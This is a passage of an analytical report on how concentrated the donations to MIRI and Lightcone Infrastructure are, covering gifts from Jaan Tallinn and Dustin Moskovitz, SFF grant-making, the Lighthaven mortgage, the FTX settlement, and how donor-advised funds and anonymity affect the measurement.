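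The estimate could change considerably. SFF's amounts are recommendations, which the two funders may not pay in full. Tallinn may hold back part of his share, and Lightcone can claim the matching money only if other people give. The table also leaves out donors who gave through other channels. If they gave another $1M in total, Moskovitz's share would fall to 49%.

Without Moskovitz's grant, the other two sources would total about $2.1M, roughly what donors have to cover in an ordinary year. So Lightcone could probably have continued its existing work without him, provided that Tallinn paid in full and other donors met the conditions for the match. His grant would pay for more than another year at that rate.

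SFF's 2026 round also includes $100,000 from Tallinn for GD Research and $276,000 from both funders for Missing Measures, two other projects that Lightcone sponsors. The table leaves out these grants, but Lightcone's 2026 return will probably include them.

Lightcone did not appear to have started another public fundraiser by early December 2026. Moskovitz's grant makes one less urgent than it was a year earlier, when Lightcone had enough cash for less than a month of spending. But Tallinn's offer of up to $493,000 in matching funds gives Lightcone a reason to ask its other supporters again.

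## One funder under several names: Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz

Tallinn and Moskovitz have each supported MIRI and Lightcone through several entities. Moskovitz's 2026 gift and Open Philanthropy's grants total about $25.9M, or 36% of MIRI's donations since 2016, which makes him and Tuna the largest source of donations in that period. Counted separately, the gift and the grants each rank below the anonymous cryptocurrency investor's donations. Tallinn's largest commitment to Lightcone is a $20M loan, so it doesn't appear in any donor table.

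### A rule for combining funders

One person's money can reach a charity as a personal gift, a grant from a foundation or donor-advised fund, a match for other people's donations, or a loan. The charity's records usually name whichever person or organization sent the payment. Tallinn has supported Lightcone with outright grants, matching funds, a mortgage, and an advance for a legal settlement.

Conversely, one fund's name can cover several people. In 2021, Tallinn and Jed McCaleb were to give a combined $8M to $12M in a single SFF round, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021). McCaleb has also given to MIRI and Lightcone under his own name. Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, carried a call for SFF's 2026 round that named only Tallinn and SFF's parent company and gave an estimate of $20M to $40M. Moskovitz joined the round later,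 so a reader who relied on the call would attribute his money to Tallinn.

Four steps deal with most of these cases.

1. Trace each gift to the household whose money it was, and add up everything from that household, whichever body paid.
2. If several people funded one gift, divide it between them in proportion to what each put in.
3. Count matching money as the matching funder's, but only the part that other donors unlocked.
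4. List loans separately. If the lender later forgives part of one, count that part as a gift.

Counting two funders with shares a and b as one adds 2ab to the sum of squares, because (a + b)² replaces a² + b². For two funders with 20% each, this adds 0.08, enough to reduce the effective number of funders from 5 to about 3.6. For a 20% funder and a 1% funder, it adds only 0.004. Missing a link between two funders therefore matters mainly when both are large.

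Separating pooled money by donor can matter just as much. In the estimate of Lightcone's 2026 funding, Moskovitz supplied 59% and Tallinn 13%, both through SFF. A table with one line for SFF would make them look like a single donor supplying 72%. SFF's list of grants has a column for the source of the money, as the copy on Longterm Wiki shows, so readers can usually avoid this mistake.

The rule assumes that a household makes its giving decisions as a unit, even when it gives through organizations with different staff. It combines gifts only when the link between them is public. If an anonymous donor was Tallinn or Moskovitz, the true concentration is higher than the calculated one. The rule also considers only whose money is given, so two friends who always follow the same adviser count as two donors.

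### How SFF's recommenders allocate Tallinn's money

SFF asks a group of people it calls recommenders to evaluate applications, so Tallinn does not simply pick the grants. They use a method called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", and Lightcone helped build its software.

Each recommender first estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each charity, and how quickly that value falls as the charity receives more. The funder similarly estimates how valuable it would be to let each recommender direct the next dollar. The software simulates many ways of delegating the money, and the recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates. In 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

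A simplified example shows how much the funder's estimates matter. Suppose a funder has $1M and lets recommender A direct $700,000 and recommender B $300,000. A would give a small laboratory the first $200,000 and a think tank everything after that. B would give the laboratory everything. The laboratory and the think tank then get $500,000 each. If the funder trusted B more and swapped the two budgets, the laboratory would get $900,000 and the think tank $100,000, even though the funder had formed no opinion of either organisation.

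The 2024 results suggest that the recommenders have their own opinions. The round had a Main Track with six recommenders and two specialised tracks, on freedom and fairness, with three each. SFF also created a simulated thirteenth recommender by averaging the estimates of the other twelve.

| Recommended by | Lightcone | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $439,000 | $0 |
| Freedom Track | $28,000 | $54,000 |
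| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 |
| Simulated average recommender | $47,000 | $0 |

MIRI got nothing from the Main Track, which gave out $11.78M. Its entire award came from the much smaller Freedom Track, which also supplied nearly all of its 2025 award. If Tallinn had wanted to give MIRI a fixed sum regardless of the advice, he could have done so more simply.

Tallinn delegates even more through SFF's speculation grants. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit.

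Whether SFF's grants should count as one donor or as several judgements depends on the question. Tallinn is one donor when assessing the risk of losing income, because all his grants would stop at once if he lost interest or lost his fortune, even with twelve recommenders. The recommenders matter to whether MIRI must please Tallinn personally, because those who liked its work could direct money to MIRI even if he did not like it. But Tallinn still supplies the money, decides how far to trust each recommender and publishes his own funding priorities. SFF publishes totals by track and not by recommender, so outsiders cannot tell how many independent judgements contributed to a grant.

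Conflicts of interest further reduce Lightcone's grants from SFF. About half of SFF's recommenders have historically had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone, many because they are friends with its staff, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. If all recommenders would have recommended the same amount, the recusals halve Lightcone's grants. The actual loss may be larger, since friends would probably have been more generous than the other recommenders.

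MIRI received at least about $3.9M from Tallinn and SFF combined. This includes the $3,372,000 MIRI credits to SFF and the $546,000 by which Tallinn's own entry grew between November 2021 and April 2026. It excludes his personal gifts before November 2021 and possibly the $1.6M match of 2025, which MIRI credits to the donors who unlocked it. A little of SFF's total, however, may have come from McCaleb.

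### The Lighthaven mortgage

Tallinn also lent $20M for Lighthaven through Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company he owns. Of this, $16.5M was to buy the hotel and $3.5M was for repairs and renovation. Interest of about $1M a year implies a rate of about 5%. The renovation cost more than the loan covered. About $3M of the rest came from SFF and Open Philanthropy, so Tallinn also donated to the building through SFF.

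The $20M is a loan that Lightcone has to repay, so it shouldn't be counted in a donor's share of donations. But a low interest rate can amount to a gift. Each percentage point below what another lender would have charged saves Lightcone $200,000 a year. A grants database wouldn't show that saving, and its size is unknown. It may be substantial, because Lightcone found commercial lenders reluctant and expensive when it tried to borrow against a smaller building next door.

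A donor can decline to give again, but a lender with a mortgage can also demand payment on a fixed date and force a sale of the property if the borrower defaults. Lightcone's interest for 2024 fell due that November, when it had about $200,000 in the bank, a fifth of what it owed. Tallinn's company agreed to wait until March. At 5%, a four-month delay on $1M is worth about $17,000, which would look trivial in a donor table, but the delay may have determined whether Lightcone could keep the campus through the winter.

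Money also flows from Lightcone to Tallinn. Lightcone owed his company, Slimrock, $2M in interest in 2025, including the deferred payment, while SFF's outright award to Lightcone for 2025 was $661,000. Lightcone therefore probably paid Slimrock more in 2025 than it received from Tallinn in grants. He wasn't a net beneficiary in any ordinary sense, because the interest was the price of borrowing the $20M he had in the property. But a calculation based only on gifts leaves out part of the relationship.

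None of these records suggest that Tallinn used the loan to influence what LessWrong publishes or who rents Lighthaven. The one documented decision, the deferral, helped Lightcone. But he could have refused it, and he would have had that power even in a year when he donated nothing.

### Who owns Lighthaven

Habryka's 2024 appeal refers to Lightcone's "ownership" of the campus. But in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will Lighthaven shut down in 2024 due to lack of funds?*, someone who appears to be Habryka wrote that a company owned by Tallinn held "100% of the equity in Lighthaven", adding that the details were "a bit messy".

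The property records fit a mortgage better than ownership by Tallinn. *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd* reports that Alameda County's records connect Slimrock to the purchase through an "assignment of rents", a clause that normally lets a lender collect a property's rental income if the borrower defaults. An owner would not need one. The FTX estate, which sued over the money Lightcone had received from FTX, said that a Lightcone company bought the hotel on 4 November 2022 and that Slimrock held a deed of trust, which serves as a mortgage in California. A mortgage also fits the jump in CFAR's assets and debts that year.

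However, none of this establishes who owns Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, the company that holds the campus, so Tallinn's ownership of the equity is unconfirmed. A company agreement or a tax return naming the owners would settle the question, but neither had been found by early December 2026.

The two descriptions may be closer than they look. Habryka has estimated that the renovated campus is worth about $20M, the same as the loan, and thought that a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only $15M. A sale at $20M would leave nothing after Lightcone repaid Slimrock, and a sale at $15M would leave Slimrock $5M short. Tallinn's company therefore had, in a loose sense, a claim on the property's whole value without owning it, which may be all the comment meant.

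### The FTX settlement and the withheld grants

Tallinn and SFF's parent company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), also provided the $1.7M that Lightcone paid the FTX estate. Lightcone had earlier asked Open Philanthropy for money to return to FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined. Tallinn's company Slimrock was on the list of FTX's creditors.

Habryka calls the $1.7M an "advance" on future grants. Tallinn would pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until he had withheld a total of $1.29M. He and Habryka agreed on that amount, which left $410,000 that Tallinn did not intend to recover.

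The advance is easy to count twice. Suppose SFF goes on to recommend $3M for Lightcone. Tallinn pays $1.71M of it and keeps $1.29M. His total support is then the $1.7M advance plus $1.71M in cash, or $3.41M. Adding the $410,000 to the full $3M gives the same answer. But adding the whole advance to the full recommendations gives $4.7M, which counts the $1.29M twice. (All three sums treat SFC's part of the advance as Tallinn's money.)

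The same arrangement explains the unusual matching rate in Lightcone's latest campaign. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match on up to $2.6M, worth up to $650,000, the amount on SFF's list. Tallinn withheld half, so the rate became 12.5% and the most Lightcone could receive was $325,000. A donor who gave $1,000 brought in $125 of Tallinn's money and reduced the outstanding advance by another $125. The reduction helps Lightcone only if SFF keeps recommending grants to it.

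How much of the $1.29M Tallinn has recovered depends on whether SFF's 2024 award of $513,500 was the full recommendation or the half left after withholding.

| Award | Withheld if $513,500 was the full amount | Withheld if $513,500 was the remaining half |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 grant | $256,750 | $513,500 |
| 2025 outright grant of $661,000 | $330,500 | $330,500 |
| 2025 match, if donors gave $2.6M | $325,000 | $325,000 |
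| Total | $912,250 | $1,169,000 |
| Left to recover | $377,750 | $121,000 |

The last column seems more likely. Habryka wrote in late 2025 that reaching the full target would bring Lightcone "very close" to receiving all of its future grants, which fits $121,000 better than $377,750. Almost every other total in the 2024 round is in whole thousands, while $513,500 is an exception and is exactly half of $1,027,000. The main evidence against this reading is that SFF evidently listed the 2025 match before withholding, so the reading requires SFF to have changed its practice between the two years.

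Based on the smaller sum that Lightcone had raised on Every.org by August 2026, Tallinn would have withheld only about $182,000 of the match. On the more likely reading, that would leave $264,000 to recover. Half of his 2026 awards would be up to $335,500, enough to cover that amount.

Lightcone's tax return shows only $158,765 from large donors and other "disqualified persons". Late payment of Tallinn's grant can't explain why this figure is so low, because most of the grant had gone out by the time SFF announced its 2024 round. SFF's list for that round gives a second figure in brackets beside most awards, and Lightcone's is $420,000. The bracketed figures are almost certainly speculation grants that SFF had already paid, since they add up to about $4.83M and SFF had paid out $4.84M in such grants.

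Lightcone was also the receiving charity for a $170,000 speculation grant to the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a separate project. Lightcone's return shows the same amount going to Europe for research. If both grants reached Lightcone's own accounts in 2024, Tallinn supplied $590,000, or 38% of the contributions on that return. The low figure would then mean either that an exempt body paid or that the return is wrong.

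Lightcone has also helped to direct Tallinn's giving. In 2023 it ran Lightspeed Grants, a funding round that aimed to give away $5M in two months. *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* explains that Lightcone owned none of this money and only recommended grants for Tallinn and other funders to make. At the time, Tallinn was Lightcone's second-biggest funder, through SFF. A donor table that listed "Lightspeed Grants" as a separate source would again split one person's money between two names.

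### Moskovitz, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz has usually given through Open Philanthropy, whose staff investigated a charity and recommended a grant, and Good Ventures, which decided whether to accept the recommendation. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI therefore count as the couple's under the rule, including the part once attributed to Ben Delo.

Assuming that a grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Moskovitz and Tuna's money is less safe for recent grants. Coefficient Giving also advises other donors, and a recent grant may come from any of them. Only a record of who paid, such as Good Ventures' own list, would show that the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

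Lightcone's case shows that Open Philanthropy's assessment of a grantee and Good Ventures' willingness to fund it can differ. Habryka reported that most of Open Philanthropy's staff working on AI risk thought LessWrong well worth funding, but that Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. The restriction covered almost any project involved in building the rationality community, even if that was a small part of its work. Habryka put this down to concern about Moskovitz's reputation. Eli Rose, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, gave a slightly different account, in which Good Ventures left the field before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue.

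Then, in 2026, SFF listed Moskovitz as the source of about $3M for Lightcone. Moskovitz may have changed his mind, SFF's recommenders may have persuaded him, or he may have objected less to a grant made through somebody else's process. Lightcone could now get money from the same fortune through a different route, which is a problem for the rule's assumption that a household decides as one. It is still right to combine the money when measuring concentration, because Moskovitz and Tuna could stop all of it.

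MIRI names Moskovitz as the donor of the 2026 gift but does not say how he paid it. He could have given personally, through Good Ventures, or through a donor-advised fund. The combined total is the same in each case, but if a foundation's grant list later includes the $10M, a reader could count it twice.

### MIRI's total from Moskovitz and Tuna

MIRI's list of top contributors credited Open Philanthropy with about $15.9M by April 2026, not including the new $10M. Adding the two gives $25.9M.

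This can be expressed as a share of $71.3M in contributions to MIRI: $57.3M recorded in its returns and accounts for 2016–2025, $12.9M from two large gifts in early 2026, and $1.1M raised in the 2025 fundraiser but missing from that year's accounts.

| Donor | Amount, 2016 to early 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, counted alone | $15.9M | 22% |
| Moskovitz, counted alone | $10.0M | 14% |
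| Moskovitz and Tuna, combined | $25.9M | 36% |
| Anonymous cryptocurrency investor of 2021 | $17.1M | 24% |

The investor's total includes the earlier gift of about $1M, made in 2017 or 2018. The investor is MIRI's largest donor of the period if the couple's gifts under different names are counted separately. When those gifts are combined, the couple gave about 50% more than the investor.

The link also lowers the effective number of donors, from about 7 to about 5 if the donors outside the few largest each gave little. Combining the 22% and 14% shares adds 2 × 0.223 × 0.140, or 0.063, to the sum of squared shares.

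These totals are approximate, because some of the $1.17M that Open Philanthropy added after 2021 may have come from donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, or may not have been for MIRI's own work. Leaving out the full $1.17M would reduce the couple's total to $24.8M and their share to 35%, still well above Jaan Tallinn's.

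## How anonymous and donor-advised gifts limit the measurement

A reader can count linked funders as one donor only when their names are public. Some of the largest gifts to MIRI were anonymous, and money for both organisations may have come through intermediaries that hide the donor. The missing names leave moderate uncertainty about MIRI's donor concentration. Moskovitz supplied 61% of the $16.3M raised around the 2025 fundraiser, and that share would rise to 79% if the anonymous donor of $2.9M were linked to him. The uncertainty is much greater for Lightcone, whose largest donor in 2024 could have given anywhere from 6% to about 90% of the contributions on its return.

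### Four kinds of missing information

People call a gift "anonymous" in several different situations, and a donor can also be named while the size of their gift stays private.

| What is missing | Who has the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The name, from everyone | Only the donor | Cryptocurrency from an unidentified address |
| The name, from the public | The charity, and the IRS if the gift is large enough | A donor listed on Schedule B |
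| The name, from the public and the charity | An intermediary | A DAF grant whose donor asked the sponsor not to name them |
| The amount | The donor and the charity | The 18 people MIRI thanked after its fundraiser |

The $2.9M gift probably belongs in the second row. MIRI wrote that the donor "reached out to us in January", so its staff had at least some contact with the donor.

The charity and the IRS can see the donors listed on Schedule B, but the public can't. Siviq reproduces the public copy of Lightcone's Schedule B, which contains a single entry with every field withheld. That entry is probably a standard placeholder, so it doesn't show that Lightcone had only one large donor.

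Even a complete Schedule B would leave some donors unidentified, because it lists the legal donor, which for a grant from a donor-advised fund is the fund's sponsor. Ten people who recommended grants through the same sponsor could appear as one contributor.

The donor largely decides whether a charity learns who recommended a DAF grant. If the donor asks for anonymity, only the sponsor knows who they are. The IRS's *Notice 2017-73* (2017) gives an example in which someone promises money to a charity and then recommends a DAF grant for the same amount. In the example, the sponsor's letter names the person, and the charity thanks them publicly. A charity's own donor list may therefore credit a person while its tax records credit a sponsor, and anyone who merges the two could count the gift twice.

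Donation websites are harder to classify. Some only process payments, while others are charities that receive the money, issue the tax receipt and then make a grant. Lightcone's Every.org page doesn't specify which arrangement applies, but a supporter's receipt would, because it names the charity that legally received the gift. If Every.org is the legal giver, Lightcone's Schedule B could list the whole $1.46M from 69 supporters under one name. Either way, Every.org has a record of each supporter's gift but publishes only the total.

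When a donor gives cryptocurrency on a public ledger such as Ethereum's, anyone can see how much moved between two addresses, but an address doesn't identify its owner. The charity may know more about the donor. MIRI recognised its anonymous investor of 2021 as an earlier donor and agreed a spending schedule with them, so it was evidently in contact with them, though it may not have known their legal name.

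Tax deductions also tend to reveal cryptocurrency donors to the charity. A US donor who deducts more than $5,000 of cryptocurrency normally needs an appraisal and the charity's signature on a tax form, but a donor who claims no US deduction needs neither. A September 2026 House bill might remove the appraisal requirement for some widely traded digital assets, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting* (2026).

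A gift's amount is usually more useful than its donor's name for measuring concentration. The $2.9M can be included in the calculation without a name, though it's unclear whether it should be combined with another donor's gifts. Knowing the names of MIRI's 18 donors wouldn't have been enough to calculate any donor's share without the lifetime totals that MIRI publishes elsewhere.

### The same $5M, given directly and through a DAF

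DAFs also distort the public support percentage on Schedule A. DAF sponsors are usually exempt from the 2% cap on large donors because they count as publicly supported charities themselves, so one person's gift through a DAF can count in full as public support.

The table illustrates the effect by adding a hypothetical $5M gift to MIRI's Schedule A for 2020–2024, assuming that only one of MIRI's existing donors was above the cap.

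| | As MIRI reported | With $5M given directly | With $5M through a DAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total support | $18.07M | $23.07M | $23.07M |
| Cap per donor | $361,380 | $461,380 | $461,380 |
| Part of the $5M that counts as public | – | $461,380 | $5,000,000 |
| All gifts above the cap (line 5) | $4.38M | $8.82M | $4.28M |
| Public support percentage | 66% | 54% | 74% |

The $5M gift lowers MIRI's percentage by 12 points if the donor gives it directly, but raises it by 8 points if the donor gives it through a donor-advised fund (DAF). In both cases, that donor supplies 23% of the counted gifts. If more of the existing donors were above the cap, both percentages would be higher, but the gap between them would still be about 20 points.

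Anyone who used line 5 to estimate the largest gift would also miss the $5M if it came through a DAF.

Lightcone's test produces a wider gap, because it excludes everything that a large direct donor gives and not just the part above a cap. If someone had added $5M to Lightcone's 2024 contributions directly, its public support would have been about 22%, below the one-third that charities normally need. Through a DAF, the same gift would have brought it to about 98%. (As a new charity, Lightcone would have kept its status for the time being.)

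In the most extreme case, a charity has only one donor. According to the law firm Adler & Colvin (2017), such a charity is a private foundation if the donor gives directly and a public charity if the donor gives through a donor-advised fund.

The exemption from the cap doesn't cover a grant that the original donor earmarked for the charity that receives it. DAF grants ordinarily qualify for the exemption, because the account holder only recommends the grant and the sponsor can legally refuse. A gift through a donation website looks more like earmarking, since the donor picks the charity when they pay. So even if Every.org is legally the giver, Lightcone may still have to treat a large gift made there as coming from the supporter.

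When donors give directly, the cap partly combines linked funders, because the tax rules treat a person, their close relatives and certain businesses they own as one donor. A couple therefore can't double their allowance by giving separately. A gift through a donor-advised fund can avoid this grouping, because the charity can treat the fund's sponsor as the donor.

None of this is evidence that donors to MIRI or Lightcone used DAFs to get round the test. People also use them for convenience, for privacy, or to take a tax deduction in a high-income year.

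### The 2017 proposal to look through DAFs

In December 2017 the IRS and the Treasury wrote that they knew some donors and charities were using donor-advised fund sponsors as intermediaries to avoid the limits on large gifts. They were considering three changes to how charities calculate public support.

1. A charity would treat a DAF grant as coming from whoever had put money into the account.
2. It would treat all anonymous contributions as coming from one person, including DAF grants whose donor the sponsor didn't identify.
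3. It could count a sponsor's grant without limit only if the sponsor stated that the money wasn't from a DAF or that no donor had recommended the grant.

With these changes, the hypothetical $5M would have affected MIRI's percentage equally by either route. The changes would also have made Schedule A a better guide to donor concentration without publishing donors' names.

The second change would have introduced its own error. Suppose a charity has total support of $10M, and so a cap of $200,000, and 50 people each give it $20,000 anonymously through DAFs. The charity would have to treat their $1M as one person's gift and exclude $800,000 of it, although no donor came near the cap. MIRI makes the same simplification when it counts all its anonymous donors as one. But the proposal would have given sponsors and donors a reason to identify themselves to the charity, because anonymous money would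 have counted for less.

The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes many disclosure rules, told the IRS in February 2020 that the proposal conflicted with existing law and was unconstitutional, according to *Case Made for Jettisoning Proposal to Change Public Support Regulation* (Bruce R. Hopkins' Nonprofit Counsel, 2020). *Comments on DAF Notice* objects more narrowly that the IRS would disregard how much discretion the sponsor had over the money.

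This second objection is reasonable as a point of tax law. The sponsor owns the money, and some sponsors investigate charities before they pay. But the objection matters less for measuring dependence on a donor, because the money will normally stop if the account holder stops recommending grants to the charity.

The IRS never turned the proposal into a rule. It set a March 2018 deadline for comments, and the public support project appeared as a new priority in the government's tax guidance plan for 2022–23, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra. The IRS's *Taxes on Taxable Distributions From Donor Advised Funds Under Section 4966* (2023), a draft regulation on DAFs, instead deals with taxes on improper payments out of the accounts. The plan for 2025–26 omitted the public support project, and EY's *IRS and Treasury 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan* (2025) notes that it was unclear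 whether the government would keep working on it.

The current plan, published on 29 September 2026, doesn't appear to have revived it. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2026-2027 Priority Guidance Plan* (2026) lists the items that matter most to charities among the plan's 121 projects, and none concerns public support. One covers "certain donor advised fund arrangements" and cites section 6033 of the tax code, which requires charities to file annual returns. Nonprofit Law Blog notes that this citation is new. The IRS may therefore be planning to change the reporting requirements for DAFs, but a charity can still count an ordinary DAF grant in full as public support.

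The plan also covers how charities report fiscal sponsorship. The IRS's decision could make it easier to separate gifts for Lightcone's own work from gifts for the projects it sponsors.

### What the IRS receives and what the public sees

The IRS receives a public charity's full Schedule B but must keep the donors' names confidential, and the public can see at most the amounts they gave.

A private foundation's public tax return lists its large contributors and the charities it paid, so a reader can follow money from a household through the foundation to a charity. A DAF sponsor publishes the charities it paid but not who recommended each grant. If a foundation pays into a DAF first, its return lists the sponsor as the recipient, and a reader can't trace the money further through these filings. In 2017 the IRS asked for comments on this use of DAFs and on whether such transfers should count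 towards the amount a foundation must pay out.

States once had access to donors' names too. California required charities that raised money there to give its attorney general the same Schedule B they sent to the IRS. Two conservative charities, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Thomas More Law Center, challenged the requirement, and on 1 July 2021 the Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*.

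The majority held that the requirement burdened donors' First Amendment freedom of association, and that California had not tailored it narrowly enough to an important interest. The state collected the forms to catch charity fraud, but it took them from tens of thousands of charities, rarely used them to open an investigation, and had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them on its website. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the court had struck down the rule for every charity when only some donors had shown they faced reprisals.

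After the decision, charities in California, including MIRI and Lightcone, no longer had to give the attorney general their donors' names. The state was supposed to keep those forms confidential, so the public lost nothing it was meant to see. The decision left the IRS's own requirement in place.

That requirement is now being challenged too, in a lawsuit the National Taxpayers Union Foundation filed in July 2026 to stop the IRS from collecting donor information (Cohn, 2026, *Taxpayer group sues IRS over donor lists*). If the foundation wins, the charity may be the only one with a full list of its donors. If charities stop preparing the schedule, the public could also lose access to the gift amounts.

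*House Republicans target tax-exempt groups with latest bills* (Cohn, 2026) describes a committee's effort in the same month to make tax-exempt groups disclose foreign funding. Such disclosure could matter here because Tallinn is Estonian and MIRI's two anonymous cryptocurrency donors of 2017 and 2018 both gave from outside the United States. The committee also considered a Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act.

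### The case for anonymity and the case for disclosure

Donors have good reasons to stay anonymous. A publicly known donor may attract harassment, or requests from hundreds of other charities. Someone known to hold millions of dollars in cryptocurrency may attract thieves, who can move the money irreversibly within minutes if they get the keys. Giving to MIRI could also hurt a donor's career. MIRI wants governments to halt the main project of the largest AI companies, and an employee of one might not want a manager to know about a gift.

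Anonymity can protect a charity's independence if the charity doesn't know who the donor is, because it then can't adjust its work to please them. This argument doesn't apply well to the $2.9M, since MIRI was in contact with the donor. When the charity knows the donor's name but the public doesn't, the donor can still influence the charity, and outsiders can't check for that influence.

The case for disclosure is stronger for an organisation that tries to change the law. MIRI spent $232,701 on lobbying in 2023 and $56,933 in 2024, according to its *Form 990* for 2024. Both sums were well within the legal limits for a charity of its size. Still, a legislator who hears MIRI's case for stopping AI development might reasonably want to know whether any large donor would profit from the policy, or has invested in a company that the policy would hurt.

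Measuring concentration requires less disclosure than checking for conflicts of interest. A charity could publish the amounts of its ten largest gifts without names and state whether any of the donors were linked. If MIRI stated that its $2.9M donor had no connection to its other large donors, that would remove the main uncertainty in its recent figures.

Such statements would have to be a standing policy. If a charity made them only when the answer was no, people would treat its silence about another donor as a yes. Even a denial reveals a little, because it rules out one possible donor.

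### How much the anonymous $2.9M could matter

One anonymous gift makes the largest donor's share uncertain, but we can bound it. Let a be the largest named donor's share and u the anonymous gift's share. If an unrelated person gave the anonymous gift, the largest donor's share is the larger of a and u. If the largest named donor gave it, that share is a + u. These bounds differ by the smaller of a and u.

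For MIRI, a is 61.3% and u is 17.8%, so identifying the anonymous donor could raise the largest share by at most 17.8 points. An anonymous gift of $100,000 could have raised it by 0.6 points. Most anonymous gifts are therefore too small to affect the result, even when there are many.

The cases in the next table are hypothetical and only test how much the result could change. No public evidence connects the anonymous donor to Moskovitz, Tallinn or anyone else.

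| Hypothetical source of the $2.9M | Largest share | Second-largest share | Effective number of donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many unrelated people, through one fund | Moskovitz, 61% | Tallinn, 10% | 2.6 |
| One person unrelated to other donors | Moskovitz, 61% | Anonymous donor, 18% | 2.4 |
| Someone linked to Tallinn | Moskovitz, 61% | Tallinn and the linked donor, 28% | 2.2 |
| Someone linked to Moskovitz | Moskovitz and the linked donor, 79% | Tallinn, 10% | 1.6 |

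The largest share is 61% in three of the four cases and higher in the fourth. So identifying the unnamed donor couldn't show that MIRI's recent funding is broad, but it could show that the funding depends more on one household than the named gifts suggest.

Unnamed gifts in the December fundraiser add slightly to the uncertainty. No gift in that fundraiser exceeded $705,157, so if one of the unnamed gifts came from the largest donor, that donor's share would rise by at most about 4 percentage points.

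The $2.9M matters less over a longer period, because it was only 4% of the $71.3M that MIRI received from 2016 to early 2026. If its donor were linked to Moskovitz and Tuna, the couple's share for those years would rise from 36% to 40%. If the cryptocurrency investor of 2021 had given it, that person's share would rise from 24% to 28%, and the couple would still be the largest source. A hidden link between the 2021 investor and another large donor would matter far more, because the investor's gifts were about six times as large as the $2.9M.

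### Why the range for Lightcone is wider

Lightcone's 2024 return leaves far more room for hidden donors, though they are hypothetical here too. It attributes $158,765 to large direct donors and other "disqualified persons", but doesn't show how much of the remaining $1.41M came from exempt bodies such as donor-advised fund sponsors.

| Assumption about 2024 | Largest donor's share |
|---|---|
| The $158,765 is correct and no exempt body gave anything | 6% to 10% |
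| Tallinn's $590,000 in early grants arrived through an exempt body, and nobody gave more | 38% |
| One person gave everything except the $158,765 through a DAF | 90% |

A correctly completed return could show the same figures in all three cases, even though Lightcone would have had at least 45 donors and no dominant one in the first case, and would have relied almost entirely on one person in the third.

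The 90% figure is arithmetically possible but hard to believe, because Lightcone was running a public fundraiser at the end of the year and several supporters described their own gifts, of up to $25,000. The 6% figure is also doubtful, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already paid out most of Lightcone's 2024 award. The true figure is probably in between, but the return doesn't contain enough detail to narrow it further.

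Lightcone's range is 84 points wide, compared with 18 for MIRI. MIRI's main unknown is the source of one gift. The size of that gift is public, and so are the size of the largest named gift and the total. For Lightcone in 2024, the total is the only firm number. Some or all of the known large grants may not be part of it, because CFAR was still receiving money for Lightcone's work.

The figures for 2026 are better because the size of Moskovitz's award was published. If he and Tallinn pay in full, he will have supplied 59% of the known $5.14M. If one supporter gave nearly all of the $1.46M on Every.org and was linked to Moskovitz, the largest share would be 87%. If unrelated donors gave another $1M through other channels and no such link existed, it would be 49%. This 38-point range is still about twice as wide as MIRI's.

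Lightcone could narrow the possible range for the largest share, without naming anyone, by publishing the size of the largest gift it received through Every.org. If that gift was $200,000, for example, a link between its donor and Moskovitz could raise the largest share to 62% at most.

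## What donor concentration does and does not say about independence

The largest-donor share shows how much money an organisation could lose if one donor stopped giving. It doesn't show whether the money comes from effective altruism (EA), or whether the donor has any say over the organisation's work. EA donors have given between 23% and 74% of MIRI's donations since 2016, depending on who counts as an EA donor. Lightcone kept hosting people regardless of their views after losing its main institutional funder, which seems to have disliked that practice. But Lightcone probably would have closed without a few other wealthy supporters.

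### Three different claims

Someone who doubts that MIRI or Lightcone is independent could mean any of these things:

- It depends on one donor, and much of its work would stop if that person stopped giving.
- It depends on EA money, and would shrink if the movement's donors lost interest or lost their fortunes.
- Its donors influence its decisions, and it says or does things that it otherwise wouldn't.

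Each claim can be true when the other two are false.

An organisation can depend on a donor who has no link to EA and no influence over it. MIRI came close to this from 2022 to 2024, when most of the donated money that became available to it came from the anonymous cryptocurrency investor. No public evidence links the investor to EA. MIRI already had the money, so the investor couldn't change MIRI's plans by threatening to withhold it.

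An organisation can also depend on EA without depending on any one donor. Suppose 200 people each give 0.5% of a charity's donations, and all of them heard about it at EA meetings. The effective number of donors is 200, but a scandal in the movement could drive many of them away at once.

Lightcone had a similar problem with much larger donors. It lost one of its three main funders when FTX collapsed in 2022, and the collapse may have contributed to the loss of another. Moskovitz discussed this in comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, a June 2024 post by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger. FTX had made Moskovitz feel the movement was gaining a range of funders, and he became "quite fixated" on the lack of them after FTX disappeared. The effective number of donors doesn't reflect such connections between funders.

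People can have influence without giving much. Borgeson and Evans sit on MIRI's board, although their recent gifts are a small part of its funding. Customers can matter too. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, doesn't appear in any donor table, but it paid about $1.2M to use Lighthaven in 2025, more than a third of the venue's revenue. Lightcone had to plan around MATS, and in late 2025 Habryka expected the programme's move to another site to disrupt Lighthaven's bookings.

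### Who counts as an EA donor

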